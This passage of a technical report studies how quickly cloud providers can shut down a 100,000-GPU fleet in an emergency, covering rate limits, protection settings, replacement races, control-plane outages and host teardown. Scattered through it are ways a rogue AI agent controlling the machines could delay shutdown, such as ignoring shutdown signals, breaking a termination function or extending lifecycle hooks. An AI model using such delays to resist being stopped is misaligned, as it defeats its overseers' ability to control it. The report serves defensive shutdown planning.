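Tripling the refill rate to 15 a second would cut the 41 minutes to about 14. A customer who requests the increase in advance has to name both ModifyInstanceAttribute and the terminate command.

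The operator often doesn't need to lift termination protection before stopping the instances, because the stop command has its own protection setting. If only termination protection is on, the operator can get stop requests for the whole fleet accepted in 575 seconds, then lift the protection and terminate the instances later. If stop protection is also on, the operator has to lift it first, again one instance at a time, so the 41-minute delay still applies.

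According to AWS's *Change instance termination protection*, an Auto Scaling group can terminate protected instances when it shrinks, so an operator can set the group's size to zero without first changing the setting on each instance. Protected instances also terminate when they are shut down from inside the guest operating system, if the customer has configured them to do so. But this requires access to every guest, which an operator may not have if an AI agent has taken over the machines.

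Termination protection does not prevent AWS itself from scheduling an instance for termination. A shutdown run by the provider could therefore avoid the 41 minutes if it doesn't use tools built for routine work. AWS Managed Services, through which AWS runs infrastructure for customers, has an automated procedure that terminates up to 50 instances per request. According to AWS's *EC2 Instance*, the procedure skips protected instances and those in Auto Scaling groups, requires AWS's approval and is expected to take 150 minutes. The reference fleet would need 250 such requests. A provider that wants a fast emergency stop has to build and test a separate procedure for it.

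Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion* describes a similar setting. A request to delete a protected machine fails, and only someone with permission to create instances can lift the protection. An operator who revokes that permission from everyone to prevent new machines from starting would also lose the ability to delete protected ones. The setting is not available for machines in managed instance groups, so this problem does not affect them.

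### Automatic replacement

Auto Scaling groups exist partly to replace failed servers. If an operator terminates 12,500 instances directly while the group's desired number is still 12,500, AWS starts launching replacements. Other software can have the same effect. An autoscaler raises or lowers the desired number to match demand. A node provisioner rents new machines when jobs in a cluster have nowhere to run, so it rents more after an operator terminates the ones those jobs were using.

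On AWS, the default rate limits favour the operator. After the burst of 1,000 that both allow, launches are as slow as restarts, at 2 a second against 20 a second for terminations. Suppose that replacements count against the launch limit, start at once and always find free hardware. After t seconds, the operator has terminated 1,000 + 20t instances and the group has launched 1,000 + 2t, so the number still running is

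12,500 − 18t

With automatic replacement on, the fleet reaches zero after 694 seconds, only two minutes later than without it, if the operator keeps finding and terminating the new instances. If the operator instead works from a list made at the start, they send the last termination request after 575 seconds, and up to 2,150 new instances, with 17,200 GPUs, are still running or starting up. The group would then keep launching instances and could restore the fleet to full size about 96 minutes after the stop began.

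Azure's limits don't give the operator this advantage. Microsoft's table for China sets the same limit for creating single machines as for deleting them, 1,500 at once and then 500 a minute. A program that created one machine for every machine deleted could keep the fleet at full size as long as hardware was available. Microsoft says its Azure Compute Fleet service can deploy up to 10,000 machines in a region with a single call. The service can also automatically replace spot machines, which customers rent at a discount on the condition that Azure may take them back.

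Deallocating machines doesn't prevent replacement either. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets*, Azure's autoscaler won't restart a deallocated machine, but it creates new ones when its rules require more capacity. An operator who deallocates a scale set also has to switch off its autoscaling rules.

Doing things in the right order avoids the race:

1. Block creation. Deny the account permission to launch instances, suspend launches in each group, and switch off autoscalers and node provisioners. Keep one emergency identity that can still change protection settings.
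2. Set every target to zero. On AWS, that means the minimum and desired numbers, and preferably the maximum too, because a scaling rule can raise the desired number as far as the maximum.
3. Terminate whatever is still running, including instances that never belonged to a group.

The first two steps need one or a few requests per group, so they should take much less time than the third. To end individual instances in a group that should otherwise stay up, the operator can use a separate AWS command that terminates an instance through its group. AWS's example includes a setting for whether to also lower the group's desired number of instances. If that number stays the same, the group launches a replacement.

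### Delays after the target is zero

A group whose target is zero may still have instances running. Several AWS settings can block or delay their termination, but each of them leaves some routes open:

| AWS setting | What it blocks or delays | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Termination protection | The terminate command | The stop command; setting the group to zero |
| Scale-in protection | Termination when the group shrinks | The terminate command; forced deletion of the group |
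| Group deletion protection | Deletion of the group | Setting the group to zero |
| Custom termination policy | Termination when the group shrinks, if the customer's function fails | The terminate command |
| Lifecycle hook | Termination, for an hour by default | Deleting the hook; forced deletion of the group |

Scale-in protection lets a customer mark instances that a group must keep when it shrinks, for example because they are running a long job. If every instance is protected, setting the group's target size to zero changes the recorded target but terminates no instances, according to AWS's *Use instance scale-in protection to control instance termination*. Turning off protection for the group affects only instances launched later, so the operator has to remove it from the existing instances or use the terminate command.

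Setting both scale-in and termination protection on an instance blocks that command as well. The operator can still bypass both settings by force-deleting the group or by terminating the instance through the group. When a Capacity Block (a reservation of GPU instances for a fixed period) ends, AWS takes the instances back even if they have scale-in protection.

With a custom termination policy, a function written by the customer chooses which instances a group terminates. If the function crashes, times out or returns an empty list, the group terminates nothing, according to AWS's *Design your applications to gracefully handle instance termination*. An intruder or rogue agent who could edit that function could therefore keep a group running without changing the protection settings.

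Lifecycle hooks can cause the longest delays. A hook holds an instance that the group has selected for termination so that the customer's software can finish requests or copy data off it. The operating system keeps running during the wait, and the GPUs may keep computing. The default timeout on AWS is one hour, more than six times as long as AWS takes to accept the reference fleet's termination requests. Software with the right permission can extend the wait to 48 hours or 100 times the hook's timeout, whichever is shorter. A hook with a ten-minute timeout could therefore hold an instance for nearly 17 hours, and one with a 30-minute timeout could hold it for the full 48.

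The operator can end the wait for each instance separately, but deleting the lifecycle hook is faster because one request can release thousands of instances. According to AWS's *DeleteLifecycleHook*, deleting a hook completes all its outstanding actions, and instances waiting to terminate then proceed.

Since January 2026, customers have also been able to keep instances whose hooks fail or time out (AWS, *EC2 Auto Scaling introduces instance lifecycle policy*, 2026). These retained instances run until someone terminates them by hand. They don't count towards the group's desired number, according to AWS's *Control instance retention with instance lifecycle policies*, so a group with a target of zero can appear to have reached it while they are still running. If the target is above zero, AWS also launches replacements for them. Deleting the hook before it times out should prevent retention,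 because AWS then treats the customer's shutdown work as complete rather than abandoned.

Azure's version of a hook allows a much shorter delay. A scale set can notify each machine before deleting it and pause the deletion for 5 to 15 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets now provide simpler management during scale-in*. Software on the machine can approve the deletion earlier, but a program that doesn't would delay it for the full period.

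On AWS, force-deleting a group avoids most of these delays because it terminates the instances without running their hooks and removes the group that would have replaced them. However, any logs or model weights that the hooks would have copied off the local disks are lost. If investigators will need that data, the operator can set each group's target size to zero, give the hooks a few minutes to finish copying, and then force-delete any group that still has instances running.

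## What a region's control plane can process

A provider that lifts its customer limits can send 12,500 stop commands to a region's control plane within seconds. The time until the servers shut down then depends on whether the control plane is working and how fast it processes the commands. Providers publish very little about this speed, but they do publish reviews of their large outages. In several of those outages, customers' machines kept running normally while stop commands failed or took hours.

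### The work behind one termination

Only the first two steps of a termination have to happen before the computation ends. The control plane records that the instance should end, then tells the host agent to shut it down. The record comes first because control planes also repair failures. According to Microsoft's early description of Azure, the software managing each cluster restarted virtual machines on healthy servers whenever it determined that a server had failed. If a host shut down an instance that the database still listed as wanted, software like this could start it again somewhere else.

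The rest can wait, sometimes for hours: detaching disks and network interfaces, releasing addresses, updating the network equipment that refers to them, returning the host to free capacity and ending the billing. During an AWS outage in October 2025, a backlog that included network updates for already terminated instances took all morning to clear. The end of billing doesn't prove that a server is off. When some of Google's virtual machines got stuck while terminating in May 2025, Google did not charge for them.

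An emergency stop should therefore send every host its shutdown command before it cleans up after any of them. Suppose a control plane has 100 workers, and a full termination takes four seconds of a worker's time, including 0.4 seconds for the first two steps. If the workers finish each instance before starting the next, the last host gets its command after about 12,500 × 4/100 = 500 seconds. If they do the first two steps for the whole fleet first, the last host gets its command after about 50 seconds.

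### Published speeds

The best-documented part of a large control plane is Protean, the Azure allocator that chooses a physical server for each new virtual machine (Hadary, Marshall and colleagues, *Protean*, 2020). One copy serves a whole zone, typically 10,000 to 100,000 servers. Many allocation agents run in parallel, each with its own copy of the zone's inventory. An agent picks a server and tries to write its choice to a shared store, which rejects the write if it conflicts with another agent's. Writes for the same server go one at a time, while writes for different servers go in parallel.

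Protean typically takes 20 milliseconds to place a virtual machine, and demand in one zone peaked at more than 2,000 requests a second. At 2,000 a second, updating the records of 12,500 instances would take a little over six seconds. Deleting an instance should be easier than placing one, because there is no server to choose. The deletions also wouldn't conflict with each other, since each eight-GPU instance has a server to itself.

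These figures cover only the bookkeeping for creating machines. Hadary and colleagues give no rate for deletions, and shutting down a server takes far longer than recording that it is free. Of the requests they measured, 94% were for a single virtual machine and only a few were for hundreds. A single agent handles all the machines in a request one after another, so a request for 12,500 would take 250 seconds. If deletions work the same way, many medium-sized requests would finish sooner than one huge one.

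A mass stop could also slow the allocator for other customers. Each allocator agent keeps a sorted list of suitable servers and updates only the entries that have changed since its last decision, normally a few tens. After a mass stop, an agent would have to update thousands of entries before it could place the next machine.

Microsoft has since upgraded the allocation system to predict how long each virtual machine will last, according to *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (2023). The predictions are meant to help pack servers more efficiently and have little to do with stopping virtual machines. *RAS Continuously Optimized Region Wide Datacenter Resource Allocation* groups Protean with Google's Borg and Facebook's Twine as cluster managers, which place containers or virtual machines on servers and manage their lifecycle. Such systems end machines every day, but not usually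 a whole fleet at once.

IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, rents cloud GPUs to simulate how light travels through the ice. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues, 2021) describes a run in which a network outage struck when the fleet had reached about 2,000 GPUs. The team quickly released all the workers by setting its cloud groups to zero instances. This supports the group method from the previous section, but the fleet was a fiftieth of the size of the reference fleet, and "quickly" doesn't give a rate. IceCube's 2019 run, on about 50,000 cloud GPUs, would be a much better guide, but no release time for it seems to be public.

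### A backlog of terminations

The most direct evidence on mass stopping comes from an accident at Google in May 2025. A configuration change disabled a feature that controlled how one part of the control plane reported virtual machines' states to other parts. Spot machines that Google was reclaiming began terminating as usual but couldn't finish. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), the unfinished terminations piled up and slowed operations for all types of virtual machine in some regions.

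At the worst point, the median time to create, modify or delete a machine in two American regions rose from seconds to minutes, and the slowest operations took hours instead of minutes. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. After deciding to reverse the change, engineers did so in 26 minutes, but response times took well over another hour to return to normal. Running machines were unaffected.

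A mass stop could cause a similar backlog if many of its terminations hung. Google's limit on concurrent operations would then add to a customer's delay. With 500 stops running at once, a slowdown from one minute to five minutes per stop would increase the time to get the reference fleet's requests accepted from 24 minutes to two hours.

Three other failures between June 2025 and February 2026 had different causes, but customers' machines kept running in those too.

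| Failure | Duration | Running machines | Could customers stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2025 | 8 h 42 min | Unaffected | Slowly; some Spot machines got stuck |
| Google, June 2025 | 3 h | Unaffected | Only when a request happened to get through |
| AWS, October 2025 | 14 h for EC2 | Unaffected | Not on hosts that had lost their lease |
| Azure, February 2026 | 12 h, in two phases | No failures reported | Many attempts failed |

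### AWS, October 2025: hosts without a lease

The AWS outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia. Two copies of a program that maintains DNS records, which translate names into network addresses, interfered with each other and left the record for DynamoDB empty. Many other AWS systems depend on DynamoDB, a database service.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one of those systems, DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM), which manages the physical hosts, or "droplets", behind EC2. DWFM holds a temporary lease on every host and has to renew it every few minutes by checking the host's state. Without DynamoDB these checks failed, and the leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. The instances on those hosts were unharmed, but their state could not be changed until DWFM had a new lease on the host.

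DynamoDB was reachable again at 2:25 am, and DWFM began renewing the leases. There were so many that renewal attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this state, in which a system is fully busy but completes no work, congestive collapse.

AWS gives no rates, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager has to renew 10,000 leases, can renew 20 a second, and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. In the first minute it renews 1,200. The other 8,800 attempts expire, and retries join the back of the queue. If the manager can't identify expired attempts, it spends the next 440 seconds processing them, and by then the retries have expired too. Emptying the queue and then adding work slowly enough to keep fewer than 1,200 attempts waiting solves the problem. Each attempt then finishes in time, and renewing all 10,000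 leases takes just over eight minutes.

AWS's engineers did much the same, but they had no established procedure for this failure, so they moved carefully. At 4:14 am they began throttling incoming work and restarting selected DWFM machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 am every host had a lease again. A host that lost its lease early could have been unreachable from the control plane for more than five hours.

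Some terminations did go through during the outage, presumably on hosts that still had a lease. An owner who could log in to an instance might also have been able to shut it down from inside, but EC2's records might not have shown this until the host had a new lease. Many customers couldn't sign in to AWS's web console until 1:25 am, or open a support case until 2:40 am.

### Google, June 2025: requests that never reached the control plane

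On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control began crashing and restarting in every region. Service Control checks that each API request has the necessary authorization and quota before the request reaches the service behind it. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to it that crashed on blank fields. Nothing triggered that code until about 10:45 am Pacific time, when a policy with blank fields was inserted and spread worldwide within seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report.

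Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had a "red button" to switch it off, and they had pressed it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control did not add jitter (random delays) to its retries. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited restarts and sent some of the traffic to other databases.

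Google's preliminary notice on the outage, in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), states that existing rented infrastructure was unaffected. Commands to stop that infrastructure still had to go through an API that was rejecting requests. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that identical requests succeeded in some places and failed in others. The failures included timeouts, server errors and false refusals of permission. A stop program that kept retrying might have got some of its commands through.

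Operators were also short of information because Google's status page was down for about the first hour, and some customers' monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud, failed too.

### Azure, February 2026: a surge after the repair

The Azure failure began at 18:03 UTC on 2 February 2026, when an automated security job blocked anonymous access to storage accounts that needed to allow it. Those accounts held extensions, small programs that Azure uses to configure and manage virtual machines. Customers in many regions got errors when they tried to create, start, stop or delete machines. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) explains the errors with new machines, which fetch extensions as they start up. A machine about to be switched off shouldn't need a new configuration program, so if stopping did depend on those files, an emergency stop procedure could skip them.

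Microsoft found and disabled the faulty job after more than three hours, then restored access region by region. Just after midnight, the repair caused a second failure. Work that had been stuck for hours resumed all at once and overloaded the service for managed identities, which programs on Azure use to sign in without storing a password. Failed requests triggered automatic retries, and when the service in the eastern United States reached capacity, the routing system sent the retries to the western one and overloaded that too.

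If three layers of software each try a failing call four times, one request can become up to 64 (4 × 4 × 4) at the bottom layer. Microsoft added capacity at 00:50 and again at 02:00, but retries overwhelmed it both times. Engineers then removed all traffic, let the servers recover and gradually readmitted the requests. Service was back to normal at 06:05.

This second phase may have been a bigger problem for a stop. An emergency program that signs in with a managed identity could have failed to get its credentials in those two regions, even if the systems that stop virtual machines were working again. A program with a second kind of credential would have avoided the problem.

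### Later failures in 2026

A few days later, on 7 February, a data centre in Azure's West US region lost power. When power returned, thousands of repair tasks arrived together at the regional systems that check servers' health and power state. Some servers needed several attempts because those systems did not prioritize well between kinds of fault. Power was fully restored at 11:29 UTC, but the last servers did not recover until 23:30. Engineers sped up the recovery by moving less important repairs further back in the queue. A mass stop would cause a similar surge, with many servers in one place needing attention at once.

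A later edition of Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that Azure's network gateways overwhelmed their control plane on 30 September, when they restarted as a large batch of postponed updates resumed. The existing throttling did not sufficiently protect critical work, and the failure lasted 5 hours and 45 minutes. Microsoft expects to finish improving the throttling and load shedding in June 2027.

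Google had two regional failures in the same period. On 20 August, maintenance on fibre-optic cables in Oregon congested the network between data centres. Google Cloud (2026) reported that management commands and requests to running services failed for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Some long-running operations took longer to recover because they still held locks, which keep two operations from changing the same resource at once. A stop command that needs one of these locks may have to wait until the earlier operation releases it.

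The other failure was a power cut on 20 October in one zone of Google's London region. The region's management systems kept waiting for replies from components in the zone without power, and attempts to delete Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers) failed more often across the region. According to Google Cloud (2026), data-processing jobs in the affected zone began responding to cancellation requests again only after the zone recovered. Anyone trying to stop a fleet during a power cut would have to make sure it didn't resume work before the stop command arrived.

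### Machines that run until told otherwise

A system is statically stable if it keeps working in its present state when something it depends on fails. If EC2 instances had needed DWFM to run, a faulty DNS entry would have shut down much of AWS's Northern Virginia region. Static stability kept the instances running, including any that someone wanted to stop.

The Azure gateway failure is an example of this design. After failing to fetch their configuration for about 30 minutes, the affected gateways loaded the last good one they had stored, which restored customers' connections. The same fallback would be a problem if the missing configuration was an order to cut a fleet off from the internet, because the gateways would reconnect it.

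A provider could reverse the rule for particular fleets, so that a host shuts down its instance when the lease expires. This would be a cloud version of Nitzberg's proposal for chips that need a message every minute. It would also address Colgan and colleagues' worry that an AI agent might compromise the systems that carry out a shutdown, because an agent that disabled the control plane would shut itself down.

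The length of the lease is hard to choose. With a 30-minute limit, a fleet in Northern Virginia could have lost around five hours of work in October 2025. For 100,000 GPUs at the price in Google's contract with SpaceX, that is nearly $6 million in rent. With a six-hour limit, the fleet would have kept running through the outage, but that limit would be far too slow as the main way of stopping a fleet in an emergency. It could still be worth having as a last resort, since it needs no working control plane. The timer would have to be on the host agent, where the customer's software can't reset it.

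### Letting stop commands through

Other improvements are easier and leave static stability intact. One is load shedding, in which an overloaded system rejects some requests immediately so that it can finish the others. All three of the big outages ended with some form of load shedding, after waiting or adding capacity had failed to help. Its effect on an emergency stop depends on which requests the system rejects. AWS plans to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue in the systems that distribute EC2's network settings. Such a limit protects the control plane, but if a provider applied it to stops and launches alike, it would hold back a mass stop just when the queue was longest.

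Rejecting launches before stops makes more sense. A launch adds work for the control plane, and a customer can usually try again later, while a stop frees a server and can't wait in an emergency.

A priority queue applies the same preference to work that the control plane has already accepted. Suppose a control plane handles 100 tasks a second and has 60,000 waiting when the reference fleet's 12,500 stops arrive. If it processes tasks in order of arrival, the stops wait ten minutes to start and finish after 12 minutes and 5 seconds. If the stops go first, they finish in 2 minutes and 5 seconds, and the other tasks are delayed by that amount. A provider would probably want a separate class of emergency stops with tighter permissions, because the priority would help less if every routine deletion had it and would invite abuse if anyone could request it.

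Prioritizing stop commands helps only if every system they depend on gives them priority. In February 2026, stop commands could have been first in Azure's virtual-machine queue and still failed because the sender couldn't sign in. A provider would need to identify everything a stop command depends on, including identity checks and databases, and either prioritize stop commands there too or remove the dependency.

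Dividing servers into self-contained groups called cells, each with its own copy of the management software, limits how far a failure spreads. Each of Azure's early clusters was a cell of about 1,000 servers with its own Fabric Controller. At that size, the reference fleet would fill about 13 cells, which could work in parallel. If each cell could stop ten servers a second, the whole fleet would take about 100 seconds to stop, compared with nearly 21 minutes for a single manager at the same speed. If one cell failed, up to 1,000 servers, or 8,000 GPUs, would keep running, but the other 12 cells would stop on time.

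AI fleets benefit less from cells than websites do. Hadary and colleagues describe large zones with more than a hundred clusters, and a website's servers may be spread over many of them. A training fleet's servers sit close together, so a few cells receive all the stop commands. A provider that tests its cells with ordinary traffic might never test whether a cell can stop all of its servers.

### What the provider can do without the API

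Providers already stop customers' machines without a request from the customer. They take back Spot machines, as Google was doing when its terminations piled up, and they clear servers for maintenance or retirement. Protean also handles requests from Azure's own platform. A provider could therefore stop a customer's whole fleet using the mechanisms already on its hosts, but it would need a way to select that customer's instances and permission to stop them all at once.

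Such a path avoids the customer's rate limits and possibly the public API as well. That might have been enough in Google's June 2025 failure, because the reported fault was in checking external requests. It would have been less useful at AWS in October, because the system that managed the hosts had collapsed. The outage also affected AWS's own staff, who did not repair key internal tools they needed for the recovery until 1:15 am, almost an hour and a half after it began.

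Safeguards against mistakes are another obstacle. Google rolls out changes in phases so that an error can't spread everywhere at once, and after May 2025 it promised to audit the checks that should have enforced this. After October 2025, AWS began adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer (which distributes traffic among servers) can remove when health checks fail. An order to shut down 12,500 healthy servers immediately looks like the kind of error these safeguards are meant to catch, so an emergency stop needs an exemption that the provider has built and tested beforehand.

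Even a switch built in advance takes time to use. Google's red button, which existed before the June failure and did only one thing, took about 25 minutes to prepare for rollout and another 15 to apply everywhere. Stopping a fleet in a single region should take less coordination than changing a service worldwide, but it would probably need more people to agree.

No large provider appears to publish how many instances a region can stop per second, or how quickly its own staff could stop a single customer's fleet. AWS commits to a public review when a significant share of control-plane requests fail, so outsiders learn how these systems fail but rarely how fast they normally run. Based on the available figures, stopping the reference fleet could take anywhere from a few seconds, if stops could be processed at the peak rate of Azure's allocator, to many hours in an outage. A provider could narrow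 that range by timing a mass stop on a newly built cluster before any customer uses it. The test would also show which hosts fail to respond and therefore need a command that bypasses the control plane.

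## Stopping a virtual machine at its host

A host agent can end a virtual machine within seconds of receiving a stop command. By default, however, it first signals the guest operating system to shut down and allows a grace period for it to do so. The GPUs may keep computing throughout that period, so an operator who needs a fast stop has to know how long it lasts and how to skip it.

### The shutdown signal and the grace period

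To request a shutdown, the hypervisor sends the guest an event defined by ACPI, a power management standard for operating systems. On Linux, the event prompts systemd, which manages background services, to stop those services and shut the system down, according to AWS's *How instance termination works*. Azure's hypervisor uses its own signal, and a driver in the Linux kernel responds by starting the same kind of shutdown.

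A training job can use the grace period to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. The signal doesn't interrupt the GPUs, which stop when the program using them exits. An intruder or AI agent that controls the guest could ignore the signal and keep computing until the grace period runs out. An emergency plan should therefore assume that every guest uses its full grace period.

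Google gives an ordinary virtual machine up to 120 seconds to shut down and a Spot machine up to 30, according to Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*. It then sends a second signal, equivalent to cutting the power, and records the machine as "TERMINATED" within a few seconds. Azure waits five minutes before it powers the machine off, according to Microsoft's *Linux and Graceful Shutdowns*, but the post is old and the figure may have changed.

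AWS publishes no exact time limit for an instance to shut down, and customers can't set one. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance termination issues* lists shutdown scripts among the reasons an instance may stay in the "shutting-down" state for more than a few minutes. After several hours, EC2 treats the instance as stuck and forcibly terminates it.

Servers wait in parallel, so a two-minute grace period normally delays the end of a mass stop by only two minutes. The exception is Google, which caps the number of operations in flight. But if all 100,000 GPUs in the reference fleet kept working until the grace period ended, they would still do about 3,300 GPU-hours of computation in two minutes, or about 8,300 in five.

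Google customers can also turn on graceful shutdown, a wait of up to six hours that comes before the ordinary 120-second one, according to Google Cloud's *About graceful shutdown*. It is off by default, but a customer, or perhaps an intruder with the customer's permissions, can enable it on an existing machine. At most 8,000 machines per project and region can go through it at once, which is fewer than the reference fleet has.

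An operator can override graceful shutdown by adding an option to the stop request. Google doesn't always allow this for machines in managed instance groups, so customers who use both features should test them together. Google itself skips or interrupts a graceful shutdown when it reclaims a Spot machine or when a host fails.

### Skipping the grace period

All three providers let customers skip the guest's shutdown, but on Google the customer has to arrange this in advance.

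| Command | Default wait for the guest | Option that skips it | When the customer sets the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS stop or terminate | No published figure | Skip OS shutdown | In the request |
| Azure power off | 5 min | Skip shutdown | In the request |
| Azure delete | No separate figure | Force delete | In the request |
| Google stop or delete | Up to 120 s; 30 s for Spot | Skip guest OS shutdown | At creation, or while the machine is stopped |
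| Google graceful shutdown, if enabled | Up to 6 h more | Skip graceful shutdown | In the request |

AWS added its option to skip the operating system shutdown in July 2025, according to *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025). A separate option, force terminate, followed in August. Despite the name, a forced termination begins with an ordinary shutdown and cuts the instance off only if that shutdown does not finish within a timeout. One request can use both options, according to AWS's *Methods for terminating an instance*. Using both is the best choice in an emergency, because the first removes the wait for shutdown and the second deals with instances that fail to terminate.

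Including both from the start is safer than adding force later. AWS intended force terminate for instances stuck in "shutting-down", but its troubleshooting instructions appear to exclude instances already in that state. A customer would have to try it on a stuck instance to find out whether it works.

On Google Cloud, a customer can set a machine to skip the guest's shutdown only when creating it or while it is stopped, according to Google Cloud's *Decrease Compute Engine instances shutdown time*, so the setting can't be enabled on a fleet that is already running. Enabling it in advance makes an emergency stop faster, but every routine stop through Google's API then skips the guest's shutdown too.

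Google's reset command takes effect immediately on a running machine, wiping its memory and restarting it without sending a shutdown signal. This ends the current computation, but a job that starts automatically at boot would soon be running again. Customers can delete machines with Google's TPUs but can't stop them.

Azure has let customers skip the graceful shutdown since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Stop-AzVM*, the option applies when the machine stays provisioned, meaning that it powers off without releasing its hardware. An operator can power off the fleet this way first and deallocate it later, when the extra time no longer matters. Microsoft's *Delete a VM and attached resources* describes a forced deletion that skips the graceful shutdown and some of the cleanup. The machine's network hardware address may take another ten minutes to become free, which only delays reuse of the address.

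Skipping the normal shutdown can damage evidence. Operating systems hold recent file changes in memory before writing them to disk, and a forced shutdown may lose those changes, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances* (2025). The lost changes could include the last log entries before the stop. Continuously sending logs to separate storage would reduce the loss.

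### Reclaiming spot instances

Before reclaiming a spot machine, AWS normally gives two minutes' warning and Azure gives at least 30 seconds. By default, Google gives no warning before the shutdown signal, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*. The guest then has up to 30 seconds, on a best-effort basis, before Google forces it to stop. Customers can choose a 120-second warning, still in preview, which raises the maximum total time to 150 seconds.

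This is the nearest thing to a routine provider-side stop. It works on GPU machines, and the guest can't extend it. But Google doesn't offer Spot versions of its bare-metal instances or its four-GPU A4X machines, so it gets no practice in stopping the reference fleet's four-GPU variant when it reclaims Spot capacity.

### What happens in a forced stop

On a Linux host that uses KVM and QEMU as its hypervisor, for example, a virtual machine is a QEMU process, and each of its virtual processors is a thread of that process. KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, lets those threads run guest code directly on the physical processor. To force a stop, the host kills the process, which the guest can't prevent. The kernel interrupts the processors running the threads and doesn't let them return to guest code. This normally takes well under a second.

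The GPU takes more work because the guest controls it directly. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes the framework that allows this. The GPU can read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor, but a hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts it to its guest's memory. The kernel has to pin that memory, or keep its data at fixed physical addresses, because the GPU might use it at any moment.

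When the host kills the process, the teardown goes roughly as follows:

1. The virtual processors stop, so the guest can't give the GPU any new tasks.
2. The kernel closes the GPU's device file and cuts off the GPU's access to main memory.
3. The driver resets the GPU, which clears its queue of tasks.
4. The kernel removes the IOMMU mappings and unpins the guest's memory.
5. The host clears the memory and prepares the GPU for its next user.

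Computation on the GPU ends at the reset at the latest. An ordinary training job stops soon after the first step, because it needs the main processor to keep sending it small tasks. But a program can loop on the GPU without new tasks, and if it uses only the GPU's own memory, the second step won't stop it either. The last two steps only prepare the server for reuse.

QEMU can also remove memory mappings while the device is still open, so unmapping may happen before the reset. If it does, slow unmapping gives the GPU more time to run. An emergency procedure should reset the GPUs before unmapping memory.

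AWS built its Nitro hypervisor on KVM and moved storage and networking onto the Nitro cards, so its virtual processors probably stop in much the same way. AWS's description of termination covers the signal to the guest and the erasure of its memory, but not the order in which a host detaches and resets its GPUs. On Google Cloud, GPUs don't stay attached to a machine once its status is "TERMINATED".

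### How long the teardown takes

Unpinning can be slow because the kernel tracks memory in pages. An eight-GPU server with two terabytes of memory has about 500 million four-kilobyte pages, or about a million if the host uses two-megabyte pages. Linux developers have published timings for parts of this work, mostly to justify speeding it up.

*vfio/type1* (2025), a proposed kernel change, cut the time to unmap eight gigabytes held in two-megabyte pages from 94 milliseconds to 31 milliseconds in a test. If the time grows in proportion to the memory, unmapping two terabytes would take about 24 seconds without the change and eight seconds with it. With small pages, the change made unmapping about 11% slower.

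Crossley (2026), in *vfio/type1*, reported a worse case from a server with a passed-through GPU. The host was unmapping 128 gigabytes of device memory as 33.6 million small pages. After the task had occupied one processor continuously for 22 seconds, a watchdog flagged the processor as hung, and the host crashed. The full unmapping would therefore have taken more than 22 seconds, and unmapping eight such regions in sequence would take about three minutes or longer.

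Crossley's patch lets the kernel pause for other work after every 64 megabytes. That should prevent the crash, but the kernel still has the same amount of work to do. A crashed host no longer runs its guest's code, but its agent can't report this to the control plane, so the server would look like a straggler.

Confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that even the host can't read it, can take much longer to stop. Annapurve (2025), in *KVM*, quotes shutdown times that Adrian Hunter of Intel measured on machines using TDX, Intel's version of the technology. Reclaiming 107 gigabytes of memory took 517 seconds. The kernel was removing each page as if the guest might still be running, which requires extra steps to keep the page safe. Hunter proposed removing the pages only after the guest had entered its teardown state, which reduced the time to 134 seconds. At those rates,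 two terabytes would take about 2.7 hours with the original method and 42 minutes with the proposed one, though larger pages might shorten both.

None of these tests covers the complete teardown of an eight-GPU server, and no provider seems to publish how long this takes. If the GPU reset comes first, a slow teardown doesn't prolong the computation. It could still slow down a mass stop on a cloud that limits how many operations can run at once and counts each stop as unfinished until the memory is free.

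### Sending commands directly to hosts

A provider that bypasses its usual queues could have a program contact the host agents directly. If the program handles P hosts at a time and spends s seconds on each, the time for H hosts is about

T = (H/P) × s

Suppose a forced stop takes ten seconds per host, including the GPU reset. Stopping the reference fleet's 12,500 hosts 100 at a time takes (12,500/100) × 10 = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes. Stopping 1,000 at a time takes 125 seconds, or about two minutes. The four-GPU variant has 25,000 hosts, so it takes twice as long either way.

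This formula assumes that the program waits for each host to finish before it contacts another, so grace periods add greatly to the total time. If each guest used Google's full 120 seconds before the ten-second forced stop, stopping all the hosts would take 27 minutes at 1,000 at a time, or four and a half hours at 100 at a time.

The program can avoid this by sending each command, getting a receipt and moving on. If delivery takes d seconds, the time becomes

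T = (H/P) × d + s

If commands go out 100 at a time and each takes a tenth of a second to deliver, the last command arrives after 12.5 seconds and the last host stops ten seconds later. Even if every guest had a two-minute grace period, the whole fleet would stop in under two and a half minutes. The program would have to collect the results separately, but that wouldn't delay any commands.

Hosts that don't respond cause similar delays. If 1% of the fleet, or 125 hosts, failed to respond and the program waited ten minutes for each, the waits would add about 12 minutes to the 21-minute case. A short timeout and a separate retry list would let the rest of the fleet stop on schedule.

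### Virtual machines that get stuck

A host agent may have crashed or lost its connection while the guest runs normally. Resending the command helps if the fault is brief, but otherwise the provider has to restart the agent or reach the server another way.

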